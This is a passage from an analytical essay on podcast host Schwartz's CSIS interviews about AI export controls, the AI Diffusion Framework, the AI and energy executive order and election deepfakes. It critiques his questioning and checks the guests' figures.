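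In the interview, Schwartz said he had heard the technology journalist Kara Swisher say that nobody in Congress or any administration had ever regulated the internet. He joked that if AI went the same way, "we could expect regulations to come in around 2060 or so," though it isn't clear whether the date was his or Swisher's. He immediately added that Washington seemed to be taking AI much more seriously than it had taken the internet. He cited Schumer's speech at CSIS a few weeks earlier and asked Hsu what she thought of the efforts so far. She said lawmakers knew there was a problem but not how to get it under control, and that "frankly, no one really knows."

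As a forecast, 2060 proved wrong for Europe a year later, when the AI Act came into force, but it has been more accurate for Congress. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, but the federal AI law that CSIS discussed on its podcast that month was still a draft.

Schwartz finished by asking whether legislation on media literacy was coming. Hsu said a few states were trying, mostly with guidelines rather than laws. Hsu had explained how convincing the fakes were and how much they frightened experts, but neither of them discussed the basic question of how often a fake changes anyone's vote.

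### The AI Diffusion Framework

Export controls are government rules that restrict which goods companies may sell to which countries. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run large AI models, but smugglers could buy the chips in other countries and send them on. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published on 13 January 2025, therefore set limits on chip sales for nearly the whole world.

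Allen explained the rule to Schwartz within hours, in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). It measured computing power in equivalents of the H100, one of the best chips made by Nvidia, and sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 trusted partners, including Canada, Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy practically as many chips as they wanted.
- Most other countries could buy the equivalent of 50,000 H100s each, or up to 100,000 if they signed an agreement with the United States to cut their ties with China in AI.
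- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy none.

For comparison, Allen said that Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s in its data centre in Tennessee, one of the largest in the world. A company from the first group, such as Microsoft, could exceed a country's quota, for example in Kenya, if it met strict security requirements. It had to keep half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any single country of the middle group. Orders below 1,700 H100 equivalents got a licence much faster.

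Before this, Allen spent several minutes explaining why the administration was in such a hurry. OpenAI's o3 model had just scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles that Chollet had designed. In November, the best models had scored about 5 percent. Schwartz repeatedly put this in plainer terms. "So our AI is just not that smart yet," he said of the earlier scores, and of the new one, "So from 5% to 85% in less than a month." These results have long been surpassed, but in January 2025 they were Allen's main evidence that AI progress had not stalled.

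Allen then quoted an opinion piece by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. The transcript has Schwartz reply, "This is really scary. I think." The last two words could be a hedge or the start of Allen's next sentence.

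Allen replied that it mattered a lot for America to get there before China, and Schwartz accepted this. He then asked about what he saw as a contradiction. The administration was trying to keep the technology from adversaries, while Silicon Valley leaders, many of whom had endorsed Trump, wanted less government control. It was a good question about politics, but Schwartz had just called the technology frightening, and he didn't ask whether anybody could control it or whether an American lead would make it less frightening.

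Schwartz guessed that the rule would hurt Nvidia's business badly. Allen said not necessarily, because Nvidia was sold out and had more than one customer for every chip its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, could produce. The rule would change where the chips went, not how many Nvidia sold. Schwartz's wrong guess was useful because many listeners would have made the same one. He might also have asked what would happen if supply caught up with demand.

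Schwartz brought up Israel as one of the "surprising countries that are allied with us" but missing from the first group. Allen said that friendship wasn't enough for membership. A country also had to be able to stop smuggling and had to side with the United States in its technology competition with China, and he said a lot of smuggling had gone through Israel. As a former AIPAC spokesman, Schwartz presumably knew that Israel would dispute this, but he answered only "I see" and didn't ask for an example or give Israel's side.

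Allen called Microsoft president Brad Smith's position on the rule neutral or perhaps mildly supportive, then quoted Smith, who was confident that Microsoft could comply with it. Schwartz properly disclosed Smith's connection to CSIS by interjecting, "CSIS trustee Brad." Allen went on to explain that the rule gave other countries a strong reason to hire American cloud companies, including Microsoft. Neither man mentioned that Smith had also co-chaired Allen's AI Council.

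When asked how countries outside the first group would react, Allen said he expected many to be pleased, because the rule offered them clarity and faster small orders. Schwartz accepted this too. He pressed harder on Senator Ted Cruz, who had written that the rule would "crush American semiconductor leadership" and that officials had drafted it in secret, without input from Congress or companies. Schwartz asked, "Is it true what he's saying though?" and got the most detailed answer of the episode.

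Allen didn't think so. He argued that China couldn't replace American chips if the US refused to sell them. Huawei, the best Chinese chip designer, had used shell companies to get TSMC to make most of its AI chips, but TSMC had since cut it off. SMIC, the best Chinese manufacturer, could process only about 20,000 suitable wafers a month, and Huawei also needed those for phones and laptops. For most countries, the alternative to American chips was therefore no AI chips at all. "No, zero chips is not an attractive offer," Schwartz agreed.

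This was a serious answer to half of what Cruz had said, but it depended on Chinese production staying small and didn't address the secrecy. Earlier in the episode, Allen had said companies complained that they got only ten days to comment on a very complicated policy. Cruz was therefore at least partly right, and Schwartz could have used Allen's remark to ask a follow-up question. Cruz later suggested that Congress might overturn the rule by a special procedure, according to *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a newsletter article that supported the rule's aims.

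The two men also left out part of the rule. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, it restricted exports of both chips and the weights of some advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anybody who copies them has the model.

Allen thought the incoming administration might like the rule because it was tough on China and encouraged building in America, though he acknowledged that Republicans such as Cruz would fight it. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

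### The energy order

Allen had warned that because the chip rule pushed companies to put their data centres in the United States, it would be "a disaster" unless the government also made it easier to build power plants. President Biden signed an order on AI and energy infrastructure the next day, and Schwartz and Allen discussed it with Majkut in CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The order told the Energy and Defense Departments to each find at least three sites on federal land where companies could build very large data centres and new clean power to run them. Using federal land would let the companies avoid state and local permits. The government also wanted to keep the cost of the extra grid capacity off households' electricity bills.

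Schwartz was most useful when he asked for technical language to be explained. When Majkut called data centres "enormous single-point loads", Schwartz asked, "What does that mean?" Majkut explained that new houses and electric cars spread demand across the grid, while a data centre draws a huge amount of power in one place and has to run all the time. This made it much easier to follow the next point, which was that utilities normally share the cost of new lines among all their customers. That is fair enough when everybody is using more electricity, but much less fair when the increase comes from one company.

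His guests talked to him in the same way. Allen said that a future data centre might need five gigawatts, and Majkut said this equalled the output of five Hoover Dams at current water levels. Schwartz had toured the dam. Majkut later compared connecting a data centre to the grid with Schwartz looking for an outlet for his guitar amplifier at a party.

Schwartz also made one argument of his own. While Allen was explaining that the politics were difficult because nobody's grandmother wants a higher electricity bill so that an AI company can make more money, Schwartz broke in to say that members of Congress "might want this in their backyard because it generates jobs." Allen said "Exactly" and went on to argue that building on federal land would avoid local opposition, since the Army wouldn't object. Schwartz's point, which he didn't raise again, weakened that argument, because if districts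 were competing for data centres, federal land would solve a smaller problem than Allen was suggesting.

Schwartz was weaker on numbers. He asked whether the order amounted to the "AI Manhattan Project" that a congressional commission had called for. Allen replied that the five largest cloud companies planned to spend about $300 billion in 2025, which he described as "coming up on half" the Pentagon's budget. Schwartz wanted a figure that listeners could picture and asked, "How much actual money is that?" Allen said it was about one out of every $60 in the American economy and called it "wrath of god money."

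Allen's figure of one dollar in 60 is wrong. If $300 billion were that share of the American economy, the economy would be worth $18 trillion, but official GDP for 2024 was a little over $29 trillion. The correct share is about one dollar in 97, so Allen overstated it by about 60 percent, even before allowing for his own caveat that some of the money would go abroad. The comparison with the Pentagon was also overstated, since its budget was around $850 billion and $300 billion is closer to a third of that than to half. Schwartz sounded surprised by both figures but didn't challenge them, and by repeating them he probably made them more memorable.

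A similar problem arose with electricity. Allen said that AI might take 10, 20 or 30 percent of a national grid of about 1,250 gigawatts within five years (roughly 125 to 375 gigawatts). "I mean, that's incredible," Schwartz said. Later in the episode Majkut spoke of perhaps 50 to 100 gigawatts over five to seven years, and nobody remarked on the difference. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, by Majkut, McGeady and colleagues, supports the lower range, estimating that data centres would need another 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Schwartz could have asked the two experts to reconcile their figures without any technical knowledge.

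He asked both Allen and Majkut whether Trump would carry out the order. Allen expected it to survive in a revised form. Majkut put the chance that the government would be implementing it as written a year later at "near zero", but thought Trump might keep many of its tools and drop the clean energy conditions. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile, and signed his own order on data centres the same day. Allen had also said the government wouldn't spend any money on the effort. Trump's order provided for loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centres, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

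### His own views on AI

In these three conversations Schwartz never said what he thought the government should do about AI. He called very powerful AI "really scary", and the growth of data centres "incredibly disruptive" and also, "I guess, exciting if you're in this line of work". He told Hsu that misinformation was a problem "Washington's going to have to figure out a way to deal with", which suggests that he expected the government to act. The joke about 2060 suggests that he wasn't confident it would act quickly. He put the objections of Silicon Valley and Cruz to Allen without saying whether he shared them.

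There is even less evidence of his views on AI safety. The dangers he asked about came from people, such as propagandists and rival governments. He didn't ask in any of the three episodes whether an AI system might behave dangerously, although he had recorded an episode about the extinction statement with Allen in June 2023. His later guests also emphasized rivals. In May 2025 he interviewed Joshua Geltzer, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, about how Biden's and Trump's AI policies compared and how to keep advanced technology away from adversaries, according to the firm's *Joshua Geltzer Featured on The Truth of the Matter Podcast* (2025). These are standard subjects for a security think tank, so they may reflect CSIS's interests more than his own.

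In The Evening, Schwartz summarised Schumer's speech at CSIS in the Wall Street Journal's terms, as an attempt to speed up innovation "while staving off a dystopian future". On 27 January 2025 he led with DeepSeek, credited the news to the New York Times, and left the interpretation to Allen, who said the company's innovation was real but the timing of the release was political.

Two weeks earlier, in the issue published on the day of the chip rule, Schwartz had cited the Financial Times's count of 20 favoured countries (Allen had counted 18) and relayed a warning from the commerce secretary about national security. He offered no opinion on the rule.
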